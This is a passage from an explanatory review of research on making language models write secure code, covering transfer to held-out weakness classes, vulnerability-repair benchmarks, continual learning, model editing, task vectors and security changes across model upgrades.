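The instruction lowered the share by at most 2.2 percentage points for any of the ten models and raised it for some. General reminders to write secure code worked much better for several of the agents in the first section. A reminder can prompt a model to apply a principle it knows, such as keeping data out of commands. But to choose a safe version, the model has to match a specific version number to a specific warning, and these models apparently couldn't do that reliably from memory.

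Supplying the versions reduced the share for every model, to between 10.9% and 27.6%. Some vulnerable versions remained because about 9% of the libraries had no release without a known vulnerability, and because the models added libraries that weren't on the list.

Stale knowledge is therefore only part of the problem. GPT-4o could not have learned about a kernel change made in December 2024 from 2023 training data, but most of the vulnerabilities in the library study were public before the models' cutoffs. Training on newer data will not be enough if the new warnings influence a model's choices less than the much larger amount of old code that doesn't follow them.

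## Whether training on some weaknesses protects against others

A security dataset covers some weakness classes and misses many others, so the value of security training depends partly on what a model learns from the examples. If it learns only specific repairs, such as passing an email address to the database separately from the query or neutralising any code in text before a web page displays it, training would help only with tasks that resemble the examples. But the model may learn a more general habit, such as checking where each input comes from and what an attacker could do with it, which could also protect against weaknesses that the examples didn't include.

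To test whether protection carries over to other weaknesses, researchers leave some weakness classes out of the security training data and then test the model on them. The model should hardly improve on these held-out classes if training teaches specific repairs, but much of the improvement should carry over if training teaches a general habit of writing secure code.

### SafeCoder's gains mostly did not carry over

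He and colleagues tested SafeCoder on 15 Python tasks from ten classes of weakness held out of its training. In three of the tasks, for example, a careless program would contain a password in its source code, where anyone reading the code could find it. In two others, the program sends a visitor to another web address, which it should check first. As in the main test, they used CodeQL to check the programs and compared the results with those of the same model after ordinary instruction tuning.

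| Model | Held-out classes, ordinary tuning | Held-out classes, SafeCoder | Change on held-out classes | Change on trained classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-1B | 61.4% | 57.4% | −4.0 points | +29.2 points |
| CodeLlama-7B | 49.3% | 50.4% | +1.1 points | +24.6 points |
| Phi-2 | 63.3% | 62.8% | −0.5 points | +21.0 points |
| Mistral-7B | 57.7% | 67.4% | +9.7 points | +26.5 points |

On average, the security rate rose by 1.6 points on held-out classes and 25.3 points on trained ones. Jingxuan He and colleagues conclude that SafeCoder does not generalise strongly. Only Mistral-7B improved noticeably on held-out classes. With 15 tasks, each one that changes from always insecure to always secure raises the average by 6.7 points, so two such changes would more than account for Mistral's gain.

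This result fits SafeCoder's masked losses, which can make a model more likely to write `markupsafe.escape` in a web application but don't represent why the program needs that call. Learning to write the call does not in itself teach a model to keep passwords out of source code.

StarCoder-1B's earlier result with SVEN's pairs alone also suggests that little protection carried over to tasks the pairs didn't cover. Its security rate rose by 11.2 points on SafeCoder's 60 test tasks, but the pairs include both the weakness class and the programming language of only 18 of them. If those 18 tasks had improved by 33 points, as they did with CodeGen in SVEN, and the other 42 had not improved at all, the overall rise would have been about 10 points. Phi-2 gained nothing from the same pairs.

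SVEN itself may transfer slightly better. Its security rate rose by 18.3 points across 91 CodeGuard+ tasks, 58 of which involved vulnerability classes outside its training data. Even if the rate rose by 33 points on the other 33 tasks, it must have risen by about 10 points on those 58. But most of SVEN's overall gain disappeared when the programs also had to work.

### SecPI's gains did

The best evidence for a general habit comes from SecPI, which trains reasoning models on reasoning traces that include a search for possible weaknesses. Wang and colleagues sorted weakness classes into an injection group and a memory-safety group. Most of the 27 injection classes involve untrusted input reaching something that interprets it, as in SQL injection and cross-site scripting. The 15 memory-safety classes include buffer overflows, integer overflows and excessive memory use. They trained QwQ 32B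 only on tasks whose classes all belonged to one group, then tested it on CWEval tasks from the other.

Their results table contains an error. For the memory-safety tasks, it lists a secure-and-correct rate of 73.3% but a secure share of working programs of only 51.3%. The secure-and-correct rate can't be the larger of the two, because broken programs lower only that rate. The figures for the injection tasks have the same problem.

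The two percentages were most likely swapped, while the gains printed beside them are correct. In that case, the secure-and-correct rate on memory-safety tasks rose by 8.9 points, close to the 9.9 in the paper's abstract, and one of those two numbers is presumably a misprint. About 90% of QwQ's memory-safety programs would also have worked before training, which is plausible given that about 84% worked on the whole benchmark. If the gains had been swapped too, only 39% would have worked before training. The table below uses the corrected percentages, with starting values calculated from the gains.

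| Trained on | Tested on | Secure and correct, before | Secure and correct, after | Secure share of working programs, before | Secure share of working programs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injection | Memory safety | 42.4% | 51.3% | 47.3% | 73.3% |
| Memory safety | Injection | 44.0% | 68.8% | 50.0% | 89.3% |

Both secure-and-correct rates rose even though fewer programs worked after training, about 70% of the memory-safety programs and 77% of the injection programs.

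Copying repairs from the training tasks can't easily explain these gains. All those tasks are in Python, which checks array indexes automatically, so a model could hardly learn from their solutions how to prevent a buffer overflow in C. It would likewise learn little about neutralising a script from a Python task about excessive memory use. All four SecPI models also improved on CWEval's tasks in C, C++, JavaScript and Go, where their secure-and-correct rates rose by 4.5 to 14.0 points.

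The content of the training tasks seems to matter less than the procedure in the traces. Training on injection tasks added 26.0 percentage points to the share of QwQ's working memory-safety programs that were secure. Training on tasks unrelated to security had added about as much across all of CWEval.

A model that habitually checks for security problems does not always identify the relevant one. Wang and colleagues searched the reasoning traces for terms connected with each task's weakness, such as "integer overflow" or "null pointer". After training on the full dataset, all of QwQ's CWEval traces contained some general security word, but QwQ mentioned only 51.8% of the relevant weaknesses, up from 14.5% before training. The true figure may be higher, since a keyword search misses weaknesses that the model describes in other words.

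The transfer experiment used only one model. Wang and colleagues separated the two groups by the classes assigned to each task, but a teacher's trace for an injection task may still mention a buffer overflow before dismissing it. The student could then have practised considering some of the held-out weaknesses. Without results for models trained and tested on the same group, it isn't clear how much of the normal gain carried over.

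The difference between SafeCoder and SecPI may be due to reasoning, model size, or both. SafeCoder's models had between one and seven billion weights, and QwQ has 32 billion. A larger model probably starts with more security knowledge to apply once it is trained to check its code. Training the same model with both methods would help to separate these explanations.

### When held-out classes resemble trained ones

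MITRE's weakness classes overlap, and some are special cases of others. Training data can therefore include the usual fix for a class even if no example is labeled with that class's number.

This is a problem for DeepGuard's held-out test. Huang and colleagues used 12 tasks from four classes: improper input validation, buffer overflow, unsafe loading of stored data and incorrect file permissions. They report that the secure share of working programs stayed high for all five models, while SVEN's dropped further for some. But the training data included out-of-bounds reads and writes, and MITRE lists both as kinds of the "held-out" buffer-overflow class. The tasks are also very similar:

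| Task from a trained class | Task from a held-out class |
|---|---|
| Return the array value at an index the user chooses, or −1 if the index is out of bounds | Return the array value at an index the user chooses |
| Copy memory from one chunk to another | Copy memory from a string to a buffer |

A model that has learned to check an index for the first task can use the same check in the second. DeepGuard's earlier results showed that its protection for Seed-Coder-8B also came from favouring certain tokens while the model wrote. If the held-out tasks need the same tokens, favouring them could help even if the model has no broader understanding of security. The share of working programs that are secure also doesn't indicate whether the models wrote more usable code.

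Wang, Peng and colleagues tested SecureVibe's coding agents on many more classes. Their test on existing projects included 78 tasks involving 48 classes absent from the training data, and their test on new web applications included 140 tasks from three such classes. They report that the security gains transferred, and that training from hints worked best on existing projects while reinforcement learning worked best on new applications. However, they counted a class as unseen if its exact number was missing from the training data, which may still have included closely related classes.

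Related weakness classes also help systems that look up examples instead of training on them. *RESCUE* (2025) reports an average gain of 3.9 points on classes missing from its knowledge base, partly because different kinds of buffer overflow share patterns. *SEEK* (2026) is designed to search for examples from neighbouring classes.

### Tree-like self-play

Chen and colleagues trained models on C and C++ functions from 110 weakness classes and tested them on 150 samples from 40 classes. It is unclear whether the two sets of classes overlap. The researchers call the 40 classes previously unseen when describing their set-up, which fits the total of 150 classes in DiverseVul, the source of the data. But when discussing the results, they describe the test as covering all 40 classes in CodeQL's standard benchmark, which suggests they chose the classes differently. They list neither set, so readers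 can't check for overlap.

The paper also gives two figures for the reduction in vulnerabilities, 24.5% and 32%. The first is close to the average reduction for the three models compared with their untrained versions. The second matches CodeLlama's reduction compared with supervised fine-tuning. The text then gives CodeLlama's remaining vulnerabilities as 27, but that is the number of files containing one, and the results table lists 34 vulnerabilities. The full counts are:

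| Model | Original | Supervised fine-tuning | Self-play without risk nodes | Tree-like self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 64 | 50 | 42 | 34 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 30 | 58 | 41 | 26 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 37 | 56 | 46 | 32 |

The untrained model is the right baseline for judging whether training helps. Compared with that baseline, CodeLlama produced 47% fewer vulnerabilities after training, while the Qwen models each produced about 13% fewer. For each Qwen model, that is a drop of only four or five vulnerabilities, which could be chance, particularly since a language model counted them. Tree-like self-play looks much better when compared with supervised fine-tuning on the Qwen models, but mainly because fine-tuning made those models worse.

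### Held-out classes are not new classes

SafeCoder's security training left out the password problem used in its test, but programmers had been warning one another about it for decades. The model's pretraining data almost certainly included such warnings, along with programs that read a password from a protected setting. The same is true of the buffer overflows and injection flaws in SecPI's test. Success on a type of weakness left out of security training may therefore show that the training draws out knowledge the model already had.

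There is good evidence that QwQ had such knowledge. With SecPI's structured prompt and no training, the share of its working programs on CWEval that were secure rose by 20.1 percentage points, about two thirds of the gain from full training. The prompt names no particular weakness, so it can't have taught the model how to fix one.

A model with a general habit may have learned to check for the dangers it knows, or to work out from a program's behaviour how somebody could abuse it. Either habit would lead to the same results on held-out classes of weakness, but the results would differ on classes that nobody had described when the training data ended.

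| What training teaches | Classes in the security training | Held-out classes known from pretraining | Classes first described after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific repairs | Improvement | Little improvement | Little improvement |
| Going through known dangers | Improvement | Improvement | Little improvement |
| Working out unfamiliar dangers | Improvement | Improvement | Improvement |

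SafeCoder's results mostly fit the first row. SecPI's fit either the second or the third. Its method gives some reason to expect the second, because the model is prompted to name possible weaknesses by their class in MITRE's list. A model can't find an entry that doesn't exist yet, but it might still recognise a new danger that resembles an old one, as prompt injection resembles SQL injection.

### A test by date

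*CVE-Factory* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing models on new problems. Its AI agents turn the public record of a disclosed vulnerability into a task with the vulnerable software, functional tests and an attack. The paper's benchmark, LiveCVEBench, has 190 such tasks, drawn from vulnerabilities published between May and December 2025 in 153 projects. A coding agent reads a bug report written as if by an ordinary user and has to repair the software.

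The researchers tested ten models, all since superseded, in several agent frameworks. The best combination, Claude Opus 4.5 in a framework called Terminus-2, repaired 42.3% of the vulnerabilities. They then compared each model's results on vulnerabilities published before and after its release. All did worse on the later ones except Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Terminus-2.

After examining the agents' steps, Luo and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to unfamiliar projects rather than to new kinds of weakness. An agent that knows a project's code can find the faulty part sooner. Qwen3-Coder made its first successful edit after an average of 6.4 steps for earlier vulnerabilities and 10.3 for later ones. On one later vulnerability, GPT-5.1-Codex spent 34 steps exploring and ran out of time while still trying to set up its testing tools.

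Most of these vulnerabilities are also new examples of old weaknesses. For example, the system created a task from a vulnerability, published in November 2025, in a WordPress plugin that displays customer testimonials. According to the bug report, putting `../` in a request makes the plugin look for templates outside its own folder. This is path traversal, the same mistake as in the file-server snippet from 2010. A model could fix it without knowing anything from after its training cutoff.

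Repair is an easier test of security awareness than writing new code, because the bug report reveals that something is wrong and, in this case, identifies the function responsible. A model writing the plugin from scratch would have to notice the danger without help. The division by release date is also imprecise, because models usually come out months after their training data ends. Some of the "earlier" vulnerabilities were therefore probably also too recent for the models to have learned about.

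Luo and colleagues' training experiment gives more direct evidence of a general habit. They fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on about 4,000 recordings of Claude Opus 4.5 working on vulnerability repairs. The trained model solved 35.8% of LiveCVEBench tasks, up from 5.3%. It also tested its repairs, which the original model had not done, and took about 58 steps per task instead of about 16. An earlier version, trained only on repairs in Python, JavaScript and Go, solved six C tasks, while the original had solved none.

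Much of this improvement didn't depend on security examples. Training on the same number of recordings from SETA, a collection of command-line tasks, produced more than half of the gain, raising the share to 21.7%. Exploring a project and testing a change are useful for any kind of repair. The vulnerability recordings added another 14 points, but the experiment doesn't show whether they would help with a class of weakness that nobody had described yet. Luo and colleagues kept the test tasks out of the training data but don't say they separated the two by date.

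### What would settle the question

The held-out tests in SafeCoder, SecPI, DeepGuard, tree-like self-play and SecureVibe all split weaknesses by class. Researchers would also have to split them by date to distinguish between the last two rows of the table of predictions.

Researchers would choose a date and use only earlier data for both pretraining and security training. The same limit would have to apply to any other model that supplies traces, repairs or labels, because a newer teacher model could pass on later information. They would then ask the trained model for new programs in which a careless answer would contain a weakness first described after that date. MITRE's listing date is too late to count as the first description, since a model's training data could have included research papers on prompt injection well before MITRE listed it.

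The requests would have to be ordinary ones that don't mention the danger. For prompt injection, a model might have to write a program that summarises customers' emails. A functional test would check the program's summary of a normal email, and a security test would send it an email with hidden instructions to reveal another customer's messages. The program would have to pass both tests to count as a success.

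A low score could still mean that the model was unfamiliar with the software involved, as in LiveCVEBench. Each task would therefore need a counterpart that uses the same recent libraries but involves an old weakness. Researchers would test the model on both sets before and after security training, and compare the change in its scores with that of a model trained on the same amount of ordinary code. If security training raised scores only on the tasks with old weaknesses, it would probably be drawing out knowledge the model already had. If it raised scores on both sets about equally, the model would have learned something that extends to new weaknesses.

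Repeating the new tasks with a description of the weakness in the prompt would also help explain why a model fails. A model that then writes secure code had failed to notice the danger, while one that still fails doesn't know how to prevent it.

The main obstacle is the small number of new vulnerability classes. Writing a hundred tasks about prompt injection would give a precise result for prompt injection but still cover only one class, so researchers might have to collect classes over several years.

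Researchers could get a quicker answer by inventing a weakness. For example, they could write a small database library that runs any text beginning with a certain symbol with an administrator's rights, and describe this behaviour in the manual without calling it dangerous. No model could have read about that flaw during pretraining, so a model would have to work out the danger from the manual to avoid it. However, an invented rule might stand out more than the behaviour behind a real vulnerability.

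## Updating the weights as vulnerabilities and models change

If security training mostly protects against weaknesses that somebody has already described, developers will have to update their models as new weaknesses appear. They can fine-tune a model again, change a small part of it directly, or replace it with a newer one. According to *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation*, fine-tuning all of a model's weights on a narrow dataset can make it forget other things, and every new model family needs its own training run.

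### Forgetting and replay

A model can forget during fine-tuning because the loss covers only the examples in the current dataset. Suppose a developer trains a model in January to keep user input out of SQL commands, and in June to keep secrets out of prompts. The June examples contain no SQL. If a weight change helps the model keep secrets out of prompts but makes unsafe SQL more likely again, the loss still falls, so training keeps the change. Researchers call a severe loss of earlier abilities catastrophic forgetting.

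Replay counters this by mixing some of the earlier examples into each new round of training:

Loss = loss on the new examples + loss on the replayed examples

SafeCoder similarly mixes ordinary programming exercises with its security examples. Replaying all the earlier examples would make each update slower than the last, so developers usually replay a sample.

In *Enhancing Continual Learning for Software Vulnerability Prediction*, Dou, Bahsi and Guerra-Manzanares (2026) tested several ways of choosing it. They used LoRA to update Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion weights. Their data were functions from before and after vulnerability fixes, mostly in C and C++, sorted into 42 two-month windows from 2018 to 2024. They sorted by the date of public disclosure because a fix often enters the code weeks before anyone outside the project knows what it is for. After each update, the model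 had to label the functions in the next window as vulnerable or fixed.

The score is macro-F1. For each label, F1 combines precision P, the share of functions given that label that deserve it, with recall R, the share of functions deserving the label that get it:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Macro-F1 is the average for the two labels. Guessing at random gives about 0.5.

| Training data for each update | Macro-F1 on the next window | Training time per update |
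|---|---|---|
| None (original Phi-2) | 0.504 | – |
| Latest window only | 0.651 | 8.7 minutes |
| All windows so far | 0.661 | 138.2 minutes |
| Latest window and a sample from the one before | 0.659 | – |
| Latest window and a sample from the three before | 0.622 | – |
| Latest window and selected older examples | 0.667 | 7.2 minutes |

The last row is the researchers' method, which selects equal numbers of vulnerable and fixed functions from the older data. Of these, 70% are examples that the model got wrong or classified with less than 70% confidence, and the rest are chosen at random. Training on all the data took 15.9 times as long as training on only the latest window, and still did slightly worse than this method.

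All these differences are small. Selective replay scored 0.016 higher than training on the latest window alone, which is unlikely to be due to chance alone (p = 0.026). But a randomly chosen window's score under selective replay would be higher than one under the latest-window method only about 55% of the time. Longer windows helped as much. Without replay, the model also scored 0.667 with three-month windows and 0.669 with one-year windows, though the test periods differ a little. The reported time saving is also puzzling, because every method made three passes through its data and replay adds examples.

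The study provides less evidence about forgetting than its design suggests. The "latest window only" method starts again from the original Phi-2 each time, so it has no earlier security training to forget. On the window just before the one it trained on, it scored 0.713, compared with 0.741 for selective replay and 0.791 for the method that replays that window. For training on all past data, Dou and colleagues list 0.661 at every distance into the past, the same as the score on future data. A model should score higher on functions it has trained on, so these figures may have been copied from the test on future data.

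Phi-2 came out in December 2023, and its pretraining data probably included some of the "future" code. More importantly for code models, the task was detection. A model that can classify old functions as vulnerable or fixed may still write the vulnerable version when asked for a new function. Nobody has run a comparable seven-year experiment on code generation.

### Editing a few weights

Model editing changes a small set of weights to alter one behaviour, without a full training run. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied it to security in *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation*. Editing could suit urgent updates because it takes minutes.

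The basic idea fits in one line of algebra. A layer of the network multiplies a hidden state h by a matrix W. Suppose h is the hidden state just before the model writes an unsafe database call, and moving the layer's output by v would make the safe call more likely. Adding this matrix to W does exactly that:

ΔW = v hᵀ / (hᵀ h)

The edit moves the output by v when the hidden state is h, by part of v when the hidden state resembles h, and not at all when it is at right angles to h. It can therefore carry over to similar programs, but it can also disrupt the output for harmless code that happens to produce a similar hidden state.

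UltraEdit, one of the methods Sun and colleagues tested, directly calculates a change to a matrix in the second-to-last layer from the hidden states and the gradients (which show how the output should move). DINM instead identifies the neurons that most influence the unwanted output and trains those, with a KL penalty to limit side effects.

The edits came from 710 of the function pairs that He and Vechev collected for SVEN, covering nine weakness classes. Each edit used up to 150 tokens of code leading up to a repair as the prompt and the next 50 tokens of the repaired function as the target. Depending on the model, UltraEdit took 57 to 103 seconds to process all 710 edits, and DINM took 85 to 229 seconds.

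The table shows the results for LLaMA-3.1-8B, including those for SafeEdit, a third method described below. The security rates are averages over three settings for how randomly the model picks its tokens, and the HumanEval scores are for the least random setting.

| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Original | UltraEdit | DINM | SafeEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security rate, nine edited classes | 67.7% | 73.5% | 79.2% | 69.9% |
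| Security rate, 17 other classes | 53.6% | 53.7% | 60.6% | 54.3% |
| HumanEval, solved at the first attempt | 38.1% | 38.9% | 24.0% | 45.7% |
| Time needed | – | 95 seconds | 179 seconds | 7.1 hours |

DINM improved security the most, even on vulnerability classes it had no examples of, but the model lost more than a third of its ability to solve ordinary problems. When tokens were sampled more randomly, the model's HumanEval score fell from 31.9% to 12.6%. UltraEdit caused no such loss in this model, but its security gain was smaller and didn't extend to other classes.

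The paper's abstract reports a 15% to 25% improvement on edited classes, but this matches only the better cases, and only as a gain relative to the starting rate. Averaged over all six models, DINM raised the security rate from 70.6% to 78.1%, and UltraEdit raised it to 75.0%.

On the other 17 classes, UltraEdit raised CodeGen-6B's security rate by 15.5 percentage points and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B's by 7.6, while the other four models hardly changed. These two were also the only models whose coding it damaged, with CodeGen's HumanEval score falling from 18.6% to 10.4% and DeepSeek's from 46.7% to 31.1%. The security rate also counts programs that do nothing useful, so some of this apparent transfer may just reflect worse code.

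Damage can also build up as a developer adds edits, which matters for a model that needs regular updates. Sun and colleagues compared 50 edits with all 710 on LLaMA-3.2-3B. With DINM, 50 edits lowered the HumanEval score from 26.7% to 23.1% and raised the security rate by less than two points. All 710 edits raised the security rate by about nine points but lowered the HumanEval score to 12.8%. With UltraEdit, this model scored 27.1% on HumanEval after 710 edits.

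### Repairing an edited model

SafeEdit, which Sun and colleagues developed, starts from a model that UltraEdit has already changed. It then trains all of the weights on ordinary programming exercises, with a penalty for moving the edited ones:

Loss = ordinary loss + μ · ‖θ_edit − θ*_edit‖²

Here θ_edit are the weights that UltraEdit changed, θ*_edit are their values just after the edit, and μ is 0.001. The penalty pulls the edited weights back towards the values that are supposed to make the code secure, while the rest of the network can adapt freely.

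SafeEdit improved DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B's coding ability but undid its security gain. The model's HumanEval score was 46.7% originally, 31.1% after UltraEdit and 59.1% after SafeEdit, so the exercises evidently taught it new skills as well as restoring old ones. But its security rate on the edited classes, which had risen from 73.2% to 76.0% with UltraEdit, fell back to 73.1%. LLaMA-3.2-3B's security rate rose at both steps, from 62.8% originally to 68.9% after UltraEdit and 77.0% after SafeEdit. The researchers didn't try SafeEdit on a model edited with DINM, which caused the worst loss of coding ability, but they expect such a model to need a stronger penalty.

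With SafeEdit, the average secure-and-correct rate of eight models on CodeGuard+ rose from 44.3% to 50.3%, and every model improved. The test didn't include models trained on the same exercises without any security edits, so some of the six-point gain probably comes from better programming in general. SafeEdit also loses most of the speed that makes editing attractive, since LLaMA-3.1-8B needed seven hours instead of a minute and a half.

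All nine edited vulnerability classes were old, so the study doesn't test whether 50 tokens of repaired code can teach a model about a vulnerability absent from its earlier training data.

### Adding and subtracting training

A task vector is the difference between a model's weights after fine-tuning and before it. It has one number for every weight, so a developer can add it to the original model, subtract it, or multiply it by a constant first. Wang, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors*, trained one copy of a model to prefer secure code and another to prefer insecure code, then combined them with the original:

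τ_sec = W_sec − W_base

τ_insec = W_insec − W_base

W_new = W_base + τ_sec − θ · τ_insec

The constant θ sets how strongly to push away from insecure code. The researchers call the method SecVecCoder and use θ = 1.5. The next table shows the formula applied to two invented weights.

| | Base | Secure copy | Insecure copy | τ_sec | τ_insec | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The copies moved apart | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.06 | −0.04 | 0.62 |
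| The copies moved together | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

In the first row, the subtraction moves the weight further in the direction that training on secure code moved it. In the second, both copies learned the same thing, perhaps how to lay out a function, and the formula more than cancels it. The method should therefore work best when the two copies differ mainly in how they handle security.

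Ordinary supervised fine-tuning doesn't achieve this. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, it produced two task vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.58, where 1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite one. The copies had mostly learned to write this kind of code, whether secure or not. SecVecCoder instead uses localized preference optimisation, the masked method from the section on preference training, because it gave a similarity of −0.52. The insecure copy trains on the same pairs with the preference reversed.

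Wang, Das and colleagues trained six models on the 803 pairs collected for SVEN and tested them on CodeGuard+ tasks. The table shows how often the models' code was both secure and correct.

| Model | Trained classes, original | Trained classes, SecVecCoder | Held-out classes, original | Held-out classes, SecVecCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 66.5% | 90.4% | 73.3% | 91.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 60.0% | 96.0% | 36.7% | 75.8% |
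| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 57.6% | 73.4% | 57.5% | 82.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 66.1% | 68.2% | 51.3% | 68.7% |
| StarCoder2-3B | 61.2% | 74.8% | 44.2% | 56.7% |
| StarCoder2-7B | 58.2% | 70.6% | 46.7% | 48.7% |

These are large gains for a method that took less than two hours per model on one graphics processor, and both vectors contributed to them. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B reached 80.2% on the trained classes with only the secure vector added, 77.9% with only the insecure vector subtracted, and 96.0% with both changes. The edited model runs as fast as the original because the arithmetic is done once, before anyone uses the model.

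DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B is the exception, gaining only 2.1 points on the trained classes. SafeCoder and SVEN did better on the same model, with 79.3% and 75.5%. Its two task vectors were also the most strongly opposed of any model's, so the angle between them doesn't predict how well the method works. Wang, Das and colleagues suspect that it needed a larger θ, though on several other models a larger θ produced code that no longer worked.

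The figures for trained classes are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers picked θ = 1.5 after comparing seven values on the same 17 tasks. They didn't use the 12 held-out tasks to choose it, but those tasks cover the same four classes as DeepGuard's held-out test. One of those classes, buffer overflows, closely resembles classes in the training data. With only 12 tasks, a single task going from always failing to always passing adds 8.3 points. The paper also has no test of ordinary programming, such as HumanEval.

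Task vectors could make updates easier to manage. A developer could store one for each weakness class, add one when a new class appears, and change or remove it later without retraining. Wang, Das and colleagues suggest separate vectors for properties such as input validation and safe library calls, but they haven't tried this, and the vectors might interfere with one another. A vector also works only on models with the same arrangement of weights as the model it came from, so a developer who switches to a different model family has to train new ones.

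### Switching to a newer model

Most programmers can't change the weights of the model they use, so they get an update when a company releases a new model. In October 2026, Santos de Moura and colleagues published the largest study so far of how such updates affect security. It covers 32 models from two proprietary and five open-weight families. For each family, they tested three successive versions of the largest model, plus smaller models where these existed. Every model wrote 100 programs for each of CWEval's 119 tasks, or 380,800 in total. The prompts didn't mention security.

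Their main measure is the gap, the share of programs that work but are insecure. The table gives changes from the first version in percentage points, so a negative number is an improvement.

| Family | First and newest version | Change in the gap, middle version | Change in the gap, newest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, GPT-5.6 Sol | −20.5 | −17.5 |
| DeepSeek | V3, V4 Pro | −1.1 | −9.4 |
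| MiniMax | M2.1, M3 | +1.0 | −5.6 |
| Qwen | Qwen 3, Qwen 3.5 | +0.5 | −5.0 |
| Z.ai | GLM 4.5, GLM 5.2 | −1.4 | −4.6 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2, Kimi K2.7 Code | +0.5 | −3.7 |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro | −6.5 | −2.7 |

In every family, the newest model had a smaller gap than the first, although Google's improvement was small enough to be due to chance. GPT-5.6 Sol had the smallest remaining gap, at 13%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the largest, at 28%. Most of the middle versions brought little or no improvement, so a programmer who upgraded once might have gained nothing.

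The gap alone understates Google's progress. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote working code 69% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 94%. Subtracting the gaps gives the rates of code that was both correct and secure, which rose from roughly 38% to 66%. The newer model is still about as likely as the older one to write working code with a vulnerability. CWEval came out before most of these models, so some may have trained on its tasks, which would inflate the improvement.

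### Old weaknesses that remain and new ones that appear

Two weaknesses survived almost every upgrade. In log injection, an attacker puts a line break into text that a program records, and whatever follows the break looks like a separate, genuine log entry. The typical program in the study writes the message unchanged:

```python
entry = f"[{timestamp}] Received: {msg}"         # what most models write
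msg = msg.replace("\r", "").replace("\n", "")    # the missing step before it
```

HTTP response splitting works the same way in the headers that a web server sends with a page. A line break in a header lets the attacker add more headers or replace the page itself. Nearly all working programs had these flaws across every model family and version, with OpenAI's models the only partial exception. GPT-5 prevented response splitting in more than half of its working programs, but its successor lost some of that gain.

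Neither weakness is new, and preventing each one takes a single line of code, so more recent training data is unlikely to help on its own. Santos de Moura and colleagues suggest adding examples of both to SafeCoder-style training data. That seems a sensible use of fine-tuning because each repair is specific.

Some newer models also made mistakes that their predecessors had avoided. In one task, models had to write a function that searches a text for whatever the user enters. Older flagship models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek wrote code that looks for the exact characters. The newest ones wrote code that treats the input as a regular expression, a pattern describing the text to match. This allows more flexible searches, but it also lets an attacker enter a pattern that keeps the computer busy for a very long time. Among the smaller models, GPT-5.6 Luna was less secure than GPT-5 mini on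 most of the 16 most troublesome weakness classes.

Cannavale, Recupito and colleagues, in *Smarter, but Not Safer*, had earlier used the same benchmark on four versions each of GPT, Claude Sonnet and Llama. They also found that no family closed the gap and that log injection and response splitting persisted. By their more generous measure, which required only one success in ten attempts, the final gap was 10% for GPT-5.2, 17.7% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 25.2% for Llama 4 Scout.

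The paper describes the proprietary models' progress as marginal, at about 5 percentage points. That figure fits only the first upgrade in each family. In the paper's own results, the gap shrank by 21.6 points from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.2, and by 12.9 points from Claude 3.5 to 4.5 Sonnet. The researchers also ran GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched off to make it comparable with the older versions, so it may do better in normal use.

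Llama's gap didn't shrink significantly, and Cannavale and colleagues concluded that open-weight models were stagnating. But all five open-weight families in the larger study improved, so Llama was probably unrepresentative. The two studies agree that models regressed on one weakness, reading past the end of an array in C. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet avoided this mistake in all of their working programs, while GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet made it in all of theirs. Cannavale and colleagues attribute this to newer models writing more ambitious low-level code. However, many weakness classes in CWEval have only one or two tasks, so a change from 0% to 100% may reflect a single function.

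Changing a library can affect security more than changing the model. When a task involved loading a YAML file, about 80% of the working Python programs were vulnerable, mostly because they used an unsafe loader that was already imported in the prompt. None of the JavaScript programs were vulnerable, because the JavaScript loader is safe by default. When the task involved checking a signed login token, Go programs got it wrong 73% of the time and Python programs only 4%, because the Python library doesn't run until the programmer names the permitted algorithm.

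Veracode, a company that sells security testing, is more pessimistic about newer models. It reports in its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* that the average security pass rate across more than 100 models is 56% and hasn't changed. But that average includes small and cheap models, so it can stay flat while the best models improve. In the company's follow-up test in August 2026, *GPT-5.6 Sol Shows Why a Better Model Isn’t a Uniformly Safer Model*, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 70%, compared with 68% for GPT-5.5. Almost all of the improvement was in Python, where the rate rose from 70% to 85%. The rate for JavaScript didn't change, C# and Java didn't improve, and log injection remained a problem.

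### What the laboratories disclose

It is unclear whether these improvements came from deliberate security training or from better programming in general, because the published material that researchers have examined mostly covers other topics. Cannavale and colleagues looked at the release documents for two of the models they studied. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.2 presented its coding ability mainly through tests of whether code works. Meta's model card for Llama 4 described efforts to stop the model from helping with catastrophic cyberattacks, but its evaluations also focused on whether code works rather than systematically checking its security. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 opens with tests of the risks that the model itself might pose.

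Companies publish many cybersecurity scores, but these tend to measure how well a model finds and exploits flaws. According to Veracode, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.5% on ExploitBench, a test of attacking software, up from 47.9% for GPT-5.5. The same upgrade gained two points on Veracode's test of writing secure code. Endor Labs, another security company, says the same about the tests that Anthropic highlighted when it launched Claude Fable 5. In Endor Labs' own test, an agent has to fix vulnerabilities in real code without breaking it. Fable 5, running in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, passed the functional tests 59.8% of the time and the security tests 19.0% of the time.

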